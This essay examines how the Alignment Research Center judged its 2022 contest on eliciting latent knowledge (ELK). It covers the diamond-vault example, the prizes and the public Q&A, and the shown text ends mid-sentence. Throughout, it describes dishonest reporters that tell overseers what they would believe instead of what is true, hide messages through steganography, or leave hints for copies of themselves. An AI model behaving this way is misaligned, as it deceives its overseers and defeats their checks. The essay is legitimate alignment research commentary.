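# When the authors of an alignment problem judge the claimed solutions

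## What does it mean for a problem's author to judge the solutions?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of the field's work goes into named open problems, in which a person or small group describes a difficulty, explains why the obvious remedies fail, and invites others to try solving it. Some of these authors also offer money for good answers and keep the right to decide which answers are good, an arrangement called author judging.

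The main case is a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in early 2022. ARC is a non-profit with no connection to the ARC Prize or its ARC-AGI benchmarks. In December 2021, it published a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The problem is to find a way to train a model to answer honestly about things that it knows but its overseers cannot check. ARC then offered prizes for proposals, answered questions about the problem in public, and judged the entries itself.

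Suppose somebody outside ARC writes up a training method and claims that it solves ELK. Broadly, ARC judges that claim, but a problem's author can hold several different powers over the problem and can keep some while giving up others.

### Four powers

An author can interpret the problem by explaining what the published statement means, or amend it by changing what a solution has to satisfy. The author can also decide whether a particular submission solves the problem, and can later endorse work that nobody entered or that the rules exclude.

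In its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it would try to answer every clarifying question in the comments. It also reserved the right to post new counterexamples there, which later entries would have to handle, and it awarded prizes "at our discretion". Four existing proposals received retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000. ARC then added the counterexamples to those proposals to its list, so later entries had to handle them too.

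A problem's author can judge a solution without publicly explaining the judgment or paying a prize. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on the board of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), submitted two rough proposals that ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered. He then posted both under the LessWrong copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals* so that ARC could explain in public why they did not qualify. ARC had already decided, but other entrants could use the explanation, and somebody had to ask for it. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* also mentions proposals from Karnofsky that ARC judged worth $15,000, but it paid him nothing because board members could not receive prizes.

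The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) divides the powers quite differently in the rules for its Millennium Prizes, worth $1 million each. A proposed solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept the proof. The institute alone decides whether they have accepted it, and it owes no explanation to the people whose work it evaluates. It has almost entirely given up interpreting the rules. On its website, it refuses direct submissions and offers no guidance beyond the written rules.

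The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a prize after the field has accepted a result. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid long before the field had formed any view, and it paid for much less than a solution. An entry could win if breaking it required a new counterexample. ARC also warned in *ELK prize results* that missing a prize "isn't a consistent signal" of a proposal's value. An ELK prize is good evidence of what ARC thought of an idea in early 2022, but rather weak evidence of what other researchers came to believe about it.

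### The written problem and the intended problem

A formal statement of a mathematical problem can leave the judge with fewer decisions, though it doesn't remove them all. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, with the flow becoming singular in finite time. The company also released a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, so the people who posed the problem didn't have to judge whether each line follows from the one before. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, although further scrutiny was still to come.

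Two weeks later, Joseph Howlett reported in the *Scientific American* article *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". The loophole probably concerns an outside force. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI claims statements C and D of the official formulation, for a fluid under a smooth external force. Statements C and D permit such a force, while A and B, which assert that flows always stay smooth, do not include one. Someone who wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force could accept the whole proof and still feel that it answers a different question.

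The written problem is the text the author published. The intended problem is what the author wanted solved, which the text may only partly capture. A proof checker can check a proof against a formal version of the written problem, but people have to judge whether that problem was the one worth solving.

Some alignment problems come fairly close to this condition. In 2026, Anthropic had automated alignment researchers (AI systems that do alignment research) try to reduce ten known failures in models. It scored their methods on safety benchmarks, then tested them on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn behavioural audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. It also gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours each on the same benchmarks, and their methods scored below the best automated ones. People can dispute whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, but they can rank the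 methods without a ruling from whoever first described the failures. Anthropic limits its optimism to "well-characterized failures", and ELK is not one of them.

### The vault and the diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem with a toy example. A diamond sits in a building full of sensors and actuators, which an AI system operates to stop thieves. At the system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show if the system took those actions. The system searches many sequences for one whose predicted video people would like. Some sequences are far too complicated for people to understand, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, so that the predicted video looks perfect.

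But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. It therefore contains the information that the diamond is gone, which the people who approve the plan don't have.

The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, with a weak AI at the controls and only clumsy tampering, and hope that its answers stay honest in harder cases. But two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state represents as true. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space, the direct translator looks through that record for the diamond. The human simulator ignores the record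 and answers with what a person watching would believe, which it works out from the video and the actions.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond on the pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief hacks the camera, then takes it | Diamond on the pedestal | "Yes" | "No" |

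The two reporters give different answers only when the camera has been hacked. Adding that case to the training data would make things worse, because the people who write the labels would see a diamond, write "yes", and so reward the human simulator.

Let *L*(*r*) be the error of a reporter *r* on the labelled examples. If the direct translator *T* and the human simulator *S* answer all of those examples alike, then *L*(*T*) = *L*(*S*), and the data do not favour *T* over *S*. A single human mistake among the labels gives *S* the lower error, since *S* copies the mistake and *T* does not. One possible fix is to minimise *L*(*r*) + *λR*(*r*) instead, where *R* penalises some structural feature of the human simulator and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

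Christiano and colleagues test such repairs with a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for a counterexample, a possible world in which the method produces the wrong reporter. Suppose the penalty *R* measures complexity. The builder argues that the penalty should favour the direct translator, because the human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The breaker responds with a bigger predictor. The dictionary grows with the predictor, with no obvious limit, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Past some point the human simulator is simpler, so the method selects it.

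A similar objection applies to better data. The builder can have the person who plans the tampering also write the labels, since that person knows what really happened. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible within human understanding would also pass that training, and it would later miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

Under ARC's worst-case standard, one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, so the breaker doesn't have to show that such a predictor is likely. The standard is this strict because ARC fears that methods that work on models of roughly human ability will fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find replacements.

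### Why ELK needs a judge

ELK does have a written statement, and most of it is measurable. Training the new model must take about as much computation as training the original. The new model must also run about as fast and do its original task about as well when nobody asks it a question. Anyone with the hardware could check these conditions. The remaining condition, which matters most, is that the model must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge and do not expect one until somebody solves the problem. Until then, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

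The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the breaker informal criteria. The model must understand the question, its answer must be plainly wrong, and it must know that the answer is wrong, for example because it correctly forecasts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place. ARC also argues that the arbiter's job is easy for now, because every method so far fails in cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew better. In such cases it hardly matters who judges, since any careful reader would reach ARC's verdict. But a contest judge also has to decide whether a counterexample is new or a slight variation on an old one, and after the contest ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls".

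An experiment cannot easily replace the judge, because the problem concerns cases in which people cannot tell what the right answer is. Researchers can run useful tests in which they know the truth and the overseer does not, but success in these tests does not establish what a more capable model would do. ARC wanted a method that works however far models scale.

The intended problem was also narrower than a newcomer might guess. ARC was interested in the situation where nobody can prevent tampering with the cameras. Some contestants proposed more cameras, or cameras that are harder to hack, which is a sensible way to keep a diamond safe but does not help in that situation.

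### Three claims about author judging

The argument for author judging is that it preserves the intended problem. If that is right, groups that took up ELK later should still try to rule out the human simulator, and should not count a result as success if a human simulator would have achieved it too. The argument would be weaker if these groups settled for questions whose answers people already know and ARC's verdicts did nothing to stop them. That would be drift, a change in a problem's meaning as new groups adopt it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes the problem as the lack of a surefire way to recover what a system knows and people do not. That is a fair summary, but the experiments a group accepts as progress are better evidence of what it takes the problem to be. ARC has also changed its own approach. Its follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection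 and ELK*, starts from the task of distinguishing cases where the diamond really stays in the vault from cases where it only appears to. A change of approach like this is different from a change in the problem, and both are different from drift among adopters.

A common complaint is that author judging delays the use of good ideas. Evidence for it would be a dated example of an idea that people shelved because ARC had found a counterexample, and that later proved useful. A long gap between proposal and use is not enough, since ideas go unused for many reasons, including a lack of suitable models to try them on. Cases where researchers pursued an idea despite a known counterexample would count against the complaint. ARC gave them grounds to do so when it wrote in its 2021 report that even some of the simplest approaches would probably play a role in a practical attempt at alignment. A worst-case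 verdict concerns what could go wrong with some possible future model, so a method that fails there may still be worth running today, but there is a risk that readers will dismiss it once they see it called "broken".

Whether author judging puts outsiders off is harder to observe, because people who stay away leave few traces. The claim would be supported by testimony from people who decided against working on the problem because success depended on ARC's opinion, or from entrants who gave up after a verdict they couldn't understand. Winners who had no earlier ties to ARC and then stayed in the field would count against it. ARC said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and it invited "dumb" questions. It received 197 proposals, so many people were not deterred, but we can't tell from that figure how many were. ELK is also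 difficult, and some people would have given up on it whoever the judge was. Separating the two causes would require evidence from contests on similarly difficult problems that relied more on a written test to judge entries.

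## How did the Alignment Research Center judge its ELK contest?

ARC accepted entries in January and February 2022, when its only researchers were Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. Holden Karnofsky, a board member who entered the contest, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that it existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. That helps explain why ARC required much less than a solution. An entrant only had to propose a strategy that ARC couldn't defeat with a counterexample it had already published.

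### Entering the game

Each entrant described a training strategy in a copy of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) template and shared the document by email. ARC wanted enough detail to implement the strategy without wondering what the entrant meant. It also accepted very vague ideas if they came with a new counterexample that ruled out the whole category.

ARC then played the breaker. In the full game, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, the breaker first describes a test case, a particular way that the predictor and the people each model the world. The builder describes the honest reporter that training should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the case is implausible, or ask for more detail and look for a contradiction. In the contest, the builder was usually an outsider, and ARC itself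 judged whether the breaker had won.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged each strategy against the counterexamples it had already published. A strategy missed the bar if the assumptions about the world in those counterexamples were enough to make it produce a bad reporter. It cleared the bar if ARC had to add a further assumption to make it fail, so a strategy could fail and still win a prize. After the contest, in the comments under ARC's results, Xu still called ELK a problem that ARC didn't know how to solve, and he guessed at a one-in-three chance of a full worst-case solution.

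### Nine assumptions

In its announcement, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed nine features of a world in which ELK is especially hard. An entry had to work in a world with all nine at once, or argue that some of them were impossible or contradicted one another. ARC described the features using Bayes nets, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. The predictor has one net, and people have another that covers everything they understand after getting help from AI assistants trained on a limited computing budget.

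Several of the features mean that honest translation takes a lot of computation. ARC assumed that the dictionary grows with the predictor, and that a single human concept such as "diamond" may depend on a fixed share of the whole predictor. The computation needed to translate even one concept can therefore grow without limit as the predictor grows.

In other counterexamples, a human simulator can reason well enough in human terms with little computation, and nobody can think of a question that would require much more. In some situations, a model can also predict what a person will believe before it has worked out what is true. These cases are a problem for any method that tries to detect the human simulator by how long it takes or how late in the model's computation it looks.

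ARC also assumed that the predictor might have a very short description, as when simple physical laws generate a huge simulation. This assumption rules out choosing whichever reporter best helps to compress the predictor, because a dishonest reporter can store the short description.

The remaining features concern tampering that leaves no trace. The predictor forecasts it, but nothing about the plan looks suspicious to a person. Afterwards there may be no experiment that would reveal it, because anyone looking through the cameras sees only a convincing simulation. The tampering also doesn't have to resemble the clumsy kind that people can spot, or even begin with the same steps.

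ARC suspected that better training data alone could not solve ELK, so it was most interested in methods that penalise something about a model's internal structure, and it held methods that penalise only behaviour to a higher bar. It also told entrants not to worry about predictors that had learned something more complicated than inference, such as an optimisation process of their own. ARC used its power to interpret the problem in these ways before it had read most of the entries.

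### A bar that could move

ARC first awarded retroactive prizes to David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000). ARC endorsed existing work by paying them. It also added the counterexamples to its list, which changed the contest for everyone else.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* illustrates how little the breaker has to establish. One proposal was to have another AI design an experiment that would show people their sensors were giving a false picture, for instance by guiding them through building an X-ray machine. ARC worried that the experiment could tamper with the sensors and produce alarming evidence even when the vault was safe. The builder might reply that exposing existing tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch, so people need to worry only when a short experiment raises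 the alarm.

ARC responded with a world in which 10*N* + 100 timesteps of tampering take *N* timesteps to undo. A quick job of 200 timesteps takes 10 to undo, so the test detects it. But a job of 2,200 timesteps takes 210 to undo, which is longer than the 200 needed for a quick job in an untouched vault, so the vault with the worst tampering looks the safest. (ARC's own figure for the long job is 1,100 timesteps, which would take only 100 to undo. That is too short if the quick job takes 200, but the argument works with a larger number.) ARC claimed only that such a world was possible, and put the burden on the builder to show that it wasn't.

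ARC could do the same through the comments while the contest was running. It said that it might post an idea there, with credit and a counterexample, if several people sent in something similar. In the notation above, *C* would then become *C* ∪ {*a*} for every later entry. Because ARC never removed anything from the list, the bar could only rise, and an idea that won one week could fall short the next.

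ARC probably didn't use this rule much against the most popular idea, rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov won $10,000 in the first round, for entries sent before 14 January, and ARC's final results list him under that idea. They also list 14 entries there from people who weren't first-round winners and presumably entered later. If ARC had posted the counterexample to Krasheninnikov's proposal and enforced it, most of those 14 should have failed to qualify, unless each needed a different counterexample. ARC said when it announced the first-round winners that it would release summaries and counterexamples after the deadline, which fits this reading.

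ARC also moved the deadline. It first planned to judge entries as they arrived until the end of January, and said it might stop earlier or later depending on how many it received. One reader commented on the announcement that the chance of an early stop made them much more hesitant to try. ARC later set the deadline at 15 February, which in practice meant whenever somebody checked the email on the morning of the 16th.

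### What the money was for

The Alignment Research Center promised $5,000 for any proposal that it thought cleared the bar. It offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered before that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. It would pay amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, new counterexamples, and entries that clarified the problem or were otherwise interesting. Someone who sent several proposals would get at least the prize for the best one, but perhaps not much more.

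There were two thresholds. A proposal met the lower one if ARC had to specify something new about the test case, and the upper one if ARC needed a new idea. ARC gave no rule for telling these apart, but a clause leaving awards to its discretion allowed it to decide. ARC also added a tier that was not in the announcement, an honourable mention worth $1,000, for good proposals that fell short of the bar.

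### Hidden messages

Some entries proposed making the reporter useful to another AI. They build on a simpler idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since only the direct translator's answers change when a thief hacks the camera. The simpler idea fails because a bad reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick any story that fits the video, then answer according to that story. Its answers vary a great deal but reveal nothing about the diamond. The Alignment Research Center had already listed this counterexample, so it gave the best of these entries honourable mentions rather than prizes.

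Entrants tried to repair the idea by rewarding useful variation. They proposed training an auxiliary model to use the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal activations. The reporter scores well if the auxiliary model does, so the penalty *R*(*r*) in the earlier formula *L*(*r*) + *λR*(*r*) becomes the auxiliary model's error. This should favour the direct translator, because an auxiliary model with limited computing power can't recover much from answers that depend on the internal state in a scrambled way, whereas honest answers describe that state in a simple form.

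ARC's first objection was steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. If a reporter can phrase "yes, the diamond is there" in 1,024 ways that a person reads as the same answer, its choice of phrasing can carry 10 bits of information to the auxiliary model without the person noticing.

Questions whose answers people don't know offer another channel. A reporter that answers *n* such yes-or-no questions according to a private code can send *n* bits. Honest answers carry *n* bits only if every combination of answers is equally likely, and otherwise carry fewer. A dishonest reporter can therefore be more useful than an honest one. ARC thought that such channels were essentially always available, so it gave an honourable mention to an entry that they could break.

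Better entries closed off ways for a bad reporter to pass messages through its answers. Some removed variation in wording, or allowed only questions with a few possible answers. Some also required the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another, so that it couldn't make up each one separately. A bad reporter would then have to encode its message in the choice of an entire possible world, one that agrees with the video and with everything else a person believes.

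ARC admitted that this may be too hard to compute. But it could imagine worlds where the computation is feasible because some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, have no bearing on any others. People could avoid asking about the moon, but the problem is harder to avoid in the vault. Whenever tampering is possible, the video leaves many facts open, including whether anybody tampered with the camera. A reporter might then answer that question in whichever way sends the most information. ARC regarded ruling this out as a substantive extra assumption about the world, and awarded prizes to the entries that forced it to make one.

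Both groups of entries failed, and their awards differed by at least $4,000 because of how much ARC had to assume to break them. To judge the entries, ARC therefore had to interpret the problem, deciding which assumptions were already part of it and which were additional. ARC's reasoning seems sound, since anyone can check that language allows synonyms, but the written rules don't settle which assumptions count as additional.

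### The other approaches

The Alignment Research Center grouped about 90% of the submissions into families by the counterexamples that broke them. The table lists the six families in which it named winning entries, counting each team once.

| Approach | Why it might favour honesty | How it fails | Entries named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | Honest answers describe the predictor's state simply | The reporter hides messages in facts the video leaves open | 16 |
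| Penalise reliance on many parts of the predictor | Honest answers and human beliefs depend on different parts | Fewer parts may reveal what a person will believe than what is true | 6 |
| Train reporters for a series of stronger predictors | Small updates might preserve early honesty | The predictor gains a new way of predicting, and imitation is the cheaper addition | 3 |
| Compress the predictor's state | Compression might discard what imitation needs | The best compression may itself use a human simulator | 2 |
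| Require continuous answers | A human simulator can change its answer abruptly | Small changes in the predictor's state may mean large changes in the world | 1 |
| Edit the predictor's state through the reporter | Edits should have plausible consequences | The reporter treats the edit as a coded instruction | 1 |

Sam Marks, the one person named for the continuity approach, won $20,000, the largest award in the first round. A hypothetical robber blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. He takes one second to raise it on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator's answer changes abruptly, from a theft on each of the first nine attempts to a safe diamond on the tenth. A penalty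 on abrupt changes should therefore count against the human simulator.

But applying the penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is the change in the predictor's internal state. ARC imagined a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" into a sentence barely alters the predictor's state but reverses the sentence's meaning, so the honest reporter is the one whose answers change abruptly.

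### How many entries won

In the first round, the Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. It said there were eight winners but named only seven, whose awards add up to the full $70,000. The eighth may be Karnofsky, whom it mentioned separately. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000.

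| | Proposals | Prizes | Share winning a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 30 | 7 | 23% |
| Afterwards | 167 | 25 | 15% |
| Whole contest | 197 | 32 | 16% |

The middle row is the final totals minus the first round, assuming that those totals include the first round and that each first-round award counts as one prize. With only 30 proposals in the first round, the fall from 23% to 15% could easily be due to chance rather than a rising bar. Another 12% of all proposals received honourable mentions, so 28% earned some money.

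Excluding those mentions, the average prize was about $7,800, much closer to the minimum than to the advertised maximum of $50,000, which nobody won. ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries and found some new tricks and counterexamples in them, but most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

### The board member's entry

ARC judged Karnofsky's proposals in the first round and published the $15,000 figure even though it could not pay him. The contest announcement had no rule about board members, so entrants learned of the exclusion when ARC named the winners. Karnofsky's name also appears in two of the families in the final results.

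Withholding the money removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but Karnofsky had other advantages. He recounts in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that he reviewed a draft of the ELK report and that its authors clarified the text in response to his questions. He therefore had an early chance to learn what they meant, and ARC's own staff still judged his ideas. ARC had two researchers and no separate group of colleagues who could judge the entry, so a more independent verdict would have required an outside judge.

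## Did public questions and answers convey what the authors meant?

Entrants could find out what ARC meant in two ways before they submitted. They could ask in the comments under the contest announcement. Or they could email a rough outline of an idea, and if the Alignment Research Center had time it would send back something like one of five assessments:

- The idea qualifies.
- It might qualify, but it needs to be clearer and address a particular issue.
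- ARC can't easily understand it.
- It is unlikely to be on track.
- It definitely doesn't qualify.

Of these, only "might qualify" came with a reason. Someone told that their outline definitely didn't qualify might have to guess which counterexample it failed on, and other entrants learned nothing from the exchange. In the comments, people could read ARC's reasoning and argue with it.

### Is ELK solved if cost doesn't matter?

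One reader asked whether the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered "ELK-unlimited", the problem without its limit on computation, to be solved. The reader had noticed that ARC's objection to one strategy, using AI to improve people's own understanding, depended on that limit. People might eventually understand everything the predictor does, but not within the limit.

Someone apparently from ARC replied that the strategy probably fails anyway, for reasons that are harder to explain. Nobody has a scheme for collecting the training data. People with AI help might never work out all the science, however long they had. A very large process of this kind might also develop reasoning with goals of its own.

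Another reader asked for an example of a strategy that ARC thought would solve ELK but need too much computing power. ARC didn't have one for models that far surpass people, and it didn't expect a very slow solution to be much easier to find than a fast one. It had stressed the computing power needed because AI-assisted science does feel as if it would work with enough of it. Without that objection, ARC would have had to explain its doubts with "increasingly weird counterexamples".

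Someone could read the whole report carefully and still conclude that cost was the strategy's only problem, because ARC had published the objection that was easiest to explain. A reader suggested telling entrants that ARC would welcome extremely expensive solutions. ARC worried that this would send newcomers in odd directions, and it never added the point to the announcement.

### Karnofsky's two stubs

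Holden Karnofsky's first rough proposal was to reward the AI for thinking in human concepts. People would inspect its internals, and it would score better if they could easily find parts that stood for diamonds, robbers and sensors. With no foreign concepts to translate, AI assistants could explain everything to people.

The first reply, apparently from Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's three authors, was that this would be uncompetitive. People might not understand the best concepts for prediction, so a developer who insisted on human concepts could end up with a worse predictor than a rival's. She thought the idea might work in practice if predictions were only slightly worse and developers coordinated, but ARC wasn't looking for that kind of solution.

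A commenter then asked why this objection didn't rule out every proposal, since they all push the AI away from something fast and simple. The answer was that ARC treats the reporter and the predictor differently. If training the reporter takes 10% of the resources needed to train the predictor, doubling that amount raises the total from 110% to 120% of what the predictor needs, an increase of about 9%. Interfering with the predictor could do far more damage, so for ELK, competitiveness mainly means not interfering with the predictor's training.

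That is a more specific requirement than the written one, which only limits the resources the new model uses and the performance it loses. A method that changed the predictor within those limits could still look wrong to ARC. A third reply, apparently from Paul Christiano, left some room for such a method, but the builder would have to show that for any alien model there is a comprehensible one that performs as well.

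Christiano also objected that if training rewards a model for having internals that people find interesting, the model may develop neurons that look interesting and do nothing. A good enough definition of "interpretable" might prevent this, but then finding the definition would be most of the work. His objection mostly restates the announcement's warning that models may learn exactly what the training rewards, but he applied it to a case that entrants could compare with their own.

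Karnofsky's second stub was to have the AI build a much smaller model that does the same prediction and reporting tasks. He hoped a human simulator would be bad at this, because a small model would struggle to imitate a larger mind's reasoning. Cotra wasn't sure and said she might come back to it. Nobody in the thread explained why it failed, although Karnofsky had posted both stubs to get explanations.

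### Who is the adversary?

One reader had discussed ELK in a group that was confused by the robber. He seemed to be an outside enemy of the vault's AI, but the group assumed that ARC was worried about the AI fooling people. The reader asked whether the AI was supposed to be working with him, and suggested an example without a robber, in which a machine that arranges carbon atoms into diamonds might make a fake diamond or a screen to put in front of the camera.

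The answer was that the two examples are basically the same, since one can imagine the vault itself putting up the screen to hide that it let the diamond go. This settled who the adversary was without adding a requirement, and the vault remained the standard example. Another reader defended the vault example as more flexible, because the AI can try to stop the theft, fail, and then merely lie about it.

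The vault example may have encouraged people to think about burglary. One reader proposed attaching to the diamond a chip that would send cryptographically signed signals. The first person to reply said that a thief could cut off the piece of diamond with the chip on it, and the proposer suggested adding more chips. Eventually someone who said they were not an ARC member explained that proposing a chip that can't be tampered with assumes the conclusion, and pointed to the page of the report that deals with extra sensors. Other commenters suggested checking how the diamond reflects light and enclosing it in thick plexiglass, but neither suggestion got a reply.

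### Corrections to the report

Readers also found mistakes. An appendix to the ELK report contains pseudocode for a penalty on reporters that rely on late steps of the predictor's computation. The code gave the reporter a question and random noise but left out the first video and the actions. Under the heading "Dumb question alert", one reader asked how such a reporter could learn anything. If the noise *ε* is independent of the situation, then *P*(answer | question, *ε*) = *P*(answer | question), and the reporter can learn only how often each answer to a question is correct.

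ARC first replied that the noise wasn't independent, because the code chose it to reproduce the situation when fed into the predictor. The reporter was supposed to reconstruct the predictor's state from the noise, with each part it reran counting against it. But a second comment pointed out that this reconstruction also requires the starting video and the actions. ARC agreed that it had made a mistake. It had been imagining a predictor that generates everything from scratch, but the one in the report generates only the second video, so the code needed both inputs as well.

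In another exchange, a reader objected that a counterexample seemed to need tampering in the training data. ARC agreed that the report had no example of the bad reporter gaining an advantage in clean data, but it supplied one and kept its verdict. In this example, whenever the diamond is in the room, a moment later it is either still there or something has happened that leaves people unsure. A reporter can then save computation by answering "still there" without checking, and nobody in training can say that it is wrong.

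### Rules that appeared only in the comments

The most consequential answer is easy to miss because it appears under a request for further reading. A reader asked for articles on penalising reporters whose answers are inconsistent across different inputs. The reader then objected that a very capable AI might realise people were comparing its answers with those of other copies, and leave hints for the copies somewhere in its environment.

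The Alignment Research Center (ARC) called this an important family of counterexamples that its report didn't really address, and agreed that in the worst case it applied to every proposal in the report. ARC still said it would "definitely give a $50k prize" for a proposal if this was the only counterexample it could find. It admitted that choosing which counterexamples to deal with first was "a complicated aesthetic judgment".

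ARC was prepared to give its top prize to a proposal that the worst-case standard, taken literally, would have rejected. Entrants couldn't have worked out this exemption from the standard, because the exemption depended on the order in which ARC wanted to tackle its problems. The announcement did tell them not to worry about predictors that had learned to optimise, unless their own training scheme encouraged this, but they would have missed the exemption if they hadn't read the replies.

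Another reader got a ruling on probability after a long argument about one proposal. The proposal was to train the reporter against a very gullible evaluator, *H*₁, punish the reporter for deception, and move on to stronger evaluators up to *H*₁₀₀, the best that people can manage. The reader hoped the reporter would learn never to deceive anyone. The reply was that it might instead learn to answer as *H*₁₀₀ would, which would still be wrong about things no human knows.

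The reader objected that the reporter never sees *H*₁₀₀'s answers. The person replying explained why this didn't matter by describing a barrel of possible reporters, from which people draw at random and keep the first that does perfectly in training. If that reporter happens to simulate *H*₁₀₀, the method has failed, and the builder has to show that training won't find it. The reader answered, "It's your game, you get to make the rules."

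The reader then suggested judging each answer with a random committee of 50 experts from a pool of 100. There are about 10²⁹ such committees, too many to simulate one by one. The reader asked whether a counterexample would still count if it was exponentially unlikely. ARC said that it would accept a method that fails with small probability "in every possible world", but a single plausible world where the method is certain to fail is still enough to reject it. An entrant with a randomised method could use this answer directly, and it is clearer than anything in the announcement.

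An answer could also help by repeating what was already in print. One reader asked whether a method could assume access to the human's Bayes net. ARC replied that ideally the method would use neither the human's net nor the AI's, since both were just ways of describing a test case. The announcement had already made much the same point, but the reader said the answer ruled out a "cheap trick" they had been planning.

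### Who answered, and who didn't get an answer

By a rough count, the thread has a little over 50 top-level comments. About 14 got no reply from anyone else, though some of those weren't really questions, and about five more seem to have got answers only from other readers. ARC's two researchers and Cotra therefore probably answered somewhat more than 30, which is a good rate for three people.

Even one of the report's authors was unsure about part of it. When a reader asked what it meant for a reporter to "compress" the predictor, Cotra said she wasn't confident she understood that part and invited her co-authors to correct her. Mark Xu then gave an example. Suppose specifying the predictor takes 1,000 bits, and only eight possible predictors would give consistent answers when paired with a certain reporter. Given the reporter, three more bits are enough to identify the predictor, because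 2³ = 8, so the reporter saves 997 bits. ARC hoped that an honest reporter would depend on more of the predictor's reasoning and so fit fewer predictors, but it already had a counterexample.

Long threads are also hard to search. One commenter, who had last looked when there were 66 comments, came back to more than a hundred and posted anyway, hoping not to repeat anyone, but got no answer. Two readers with different proposals received almost the same paragraph about a reporter that reasons like the best-informed human. ARC had little time for these exchanges. When it extended the contest, it mentioned that Xu was handling all the reviews.

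ARC also asked entrants to keep their submissions private until 15 February, so the thread could help people understand the problem but contained few examples of ARC applying its bar to entries. One unsuccessful entrant later posted their proposal, which trained a deliberate human simulator and penalised the real reporter for resembling it. They guessed that their own counterexample was too obvious, that somebody had already had the idea, or that an existing counterexample covered it. The only response was a thank-you. With an explanation like the ones Karnofsky received for his first stub, this person and other readers would have known which guess was right.

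The public answers exposed hidden assumptions better than a private verdict would have, and they let readers correct ARC when it was wrong. They worked less well on the central question of what a model knows. ARC's criteria for a clear failure require the model to understand the question, and ARC says in its report that being able to predict how people would answer hypothetical versions of the question is enough. In an objection that received no reply, one reader said this shows only that the model knows how people talk. It might predict that people will say "the diamond is gone" when they are told so in a story, without connecting those words to the real diamond. If the objection is right, a breaker could meet ARC's test for understanding with a model that doesn't understand the question.

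## How reliable were the authors' verdicts?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected that some of its verdicts were wrong. When it announced the final results, it said that its standards had differed slightly between the first and second halves of the contest, and that it had "no doubt made plenty of mistakes". It apologised for the mistakes but didn't plan to correct them because it didn't have time.

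ARC didn't say which half it had judged more strictly, and outsiders can't work it out. It left entrants to publish their own proposals, so nobody else has a complete set to judge again. Most of the evidence about individual verdicts comes from people who disputed them in public. They are not a representative sample, because somebody who won a prize by mistake had no reason to complain.

The results describe one borderline case. Some entrants proposed penalising a reporter for reading too many parts of the predictor, an idea to which ARC had already published a counterexample. Others proposed training another model, a reconstructor, to predict the camera footage from the parts the reporter had read, and penalising the reporter if the reconstructor succeeded. ARC replied that some parts with a low penalty might still reveal what a person would believe. This objection has the same structure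 as the published counterexample but isn't technically the same, and ARC found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether to award a prize. Most of these entries had other components that required a more complex counterexample, so ARC usually didn't have to decide.

### P.'s fifth proposal

The fifth proposal from an entrant called P. received an honourable mention. P. commented under the results that no known counterexample broke the proposal.

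Most entrants wanted to train a reporter that goes from the predictor's internal state to an answer. P. wanted to train a model in the opposite direction. Given a question *Q* and an answer *A*, such as "What is on the pedestal?" and "A diamond", the model generates the predictor's internal state *z*, including the footage. To answer a new question, people would try every possible answer and choose the one with the highest value of

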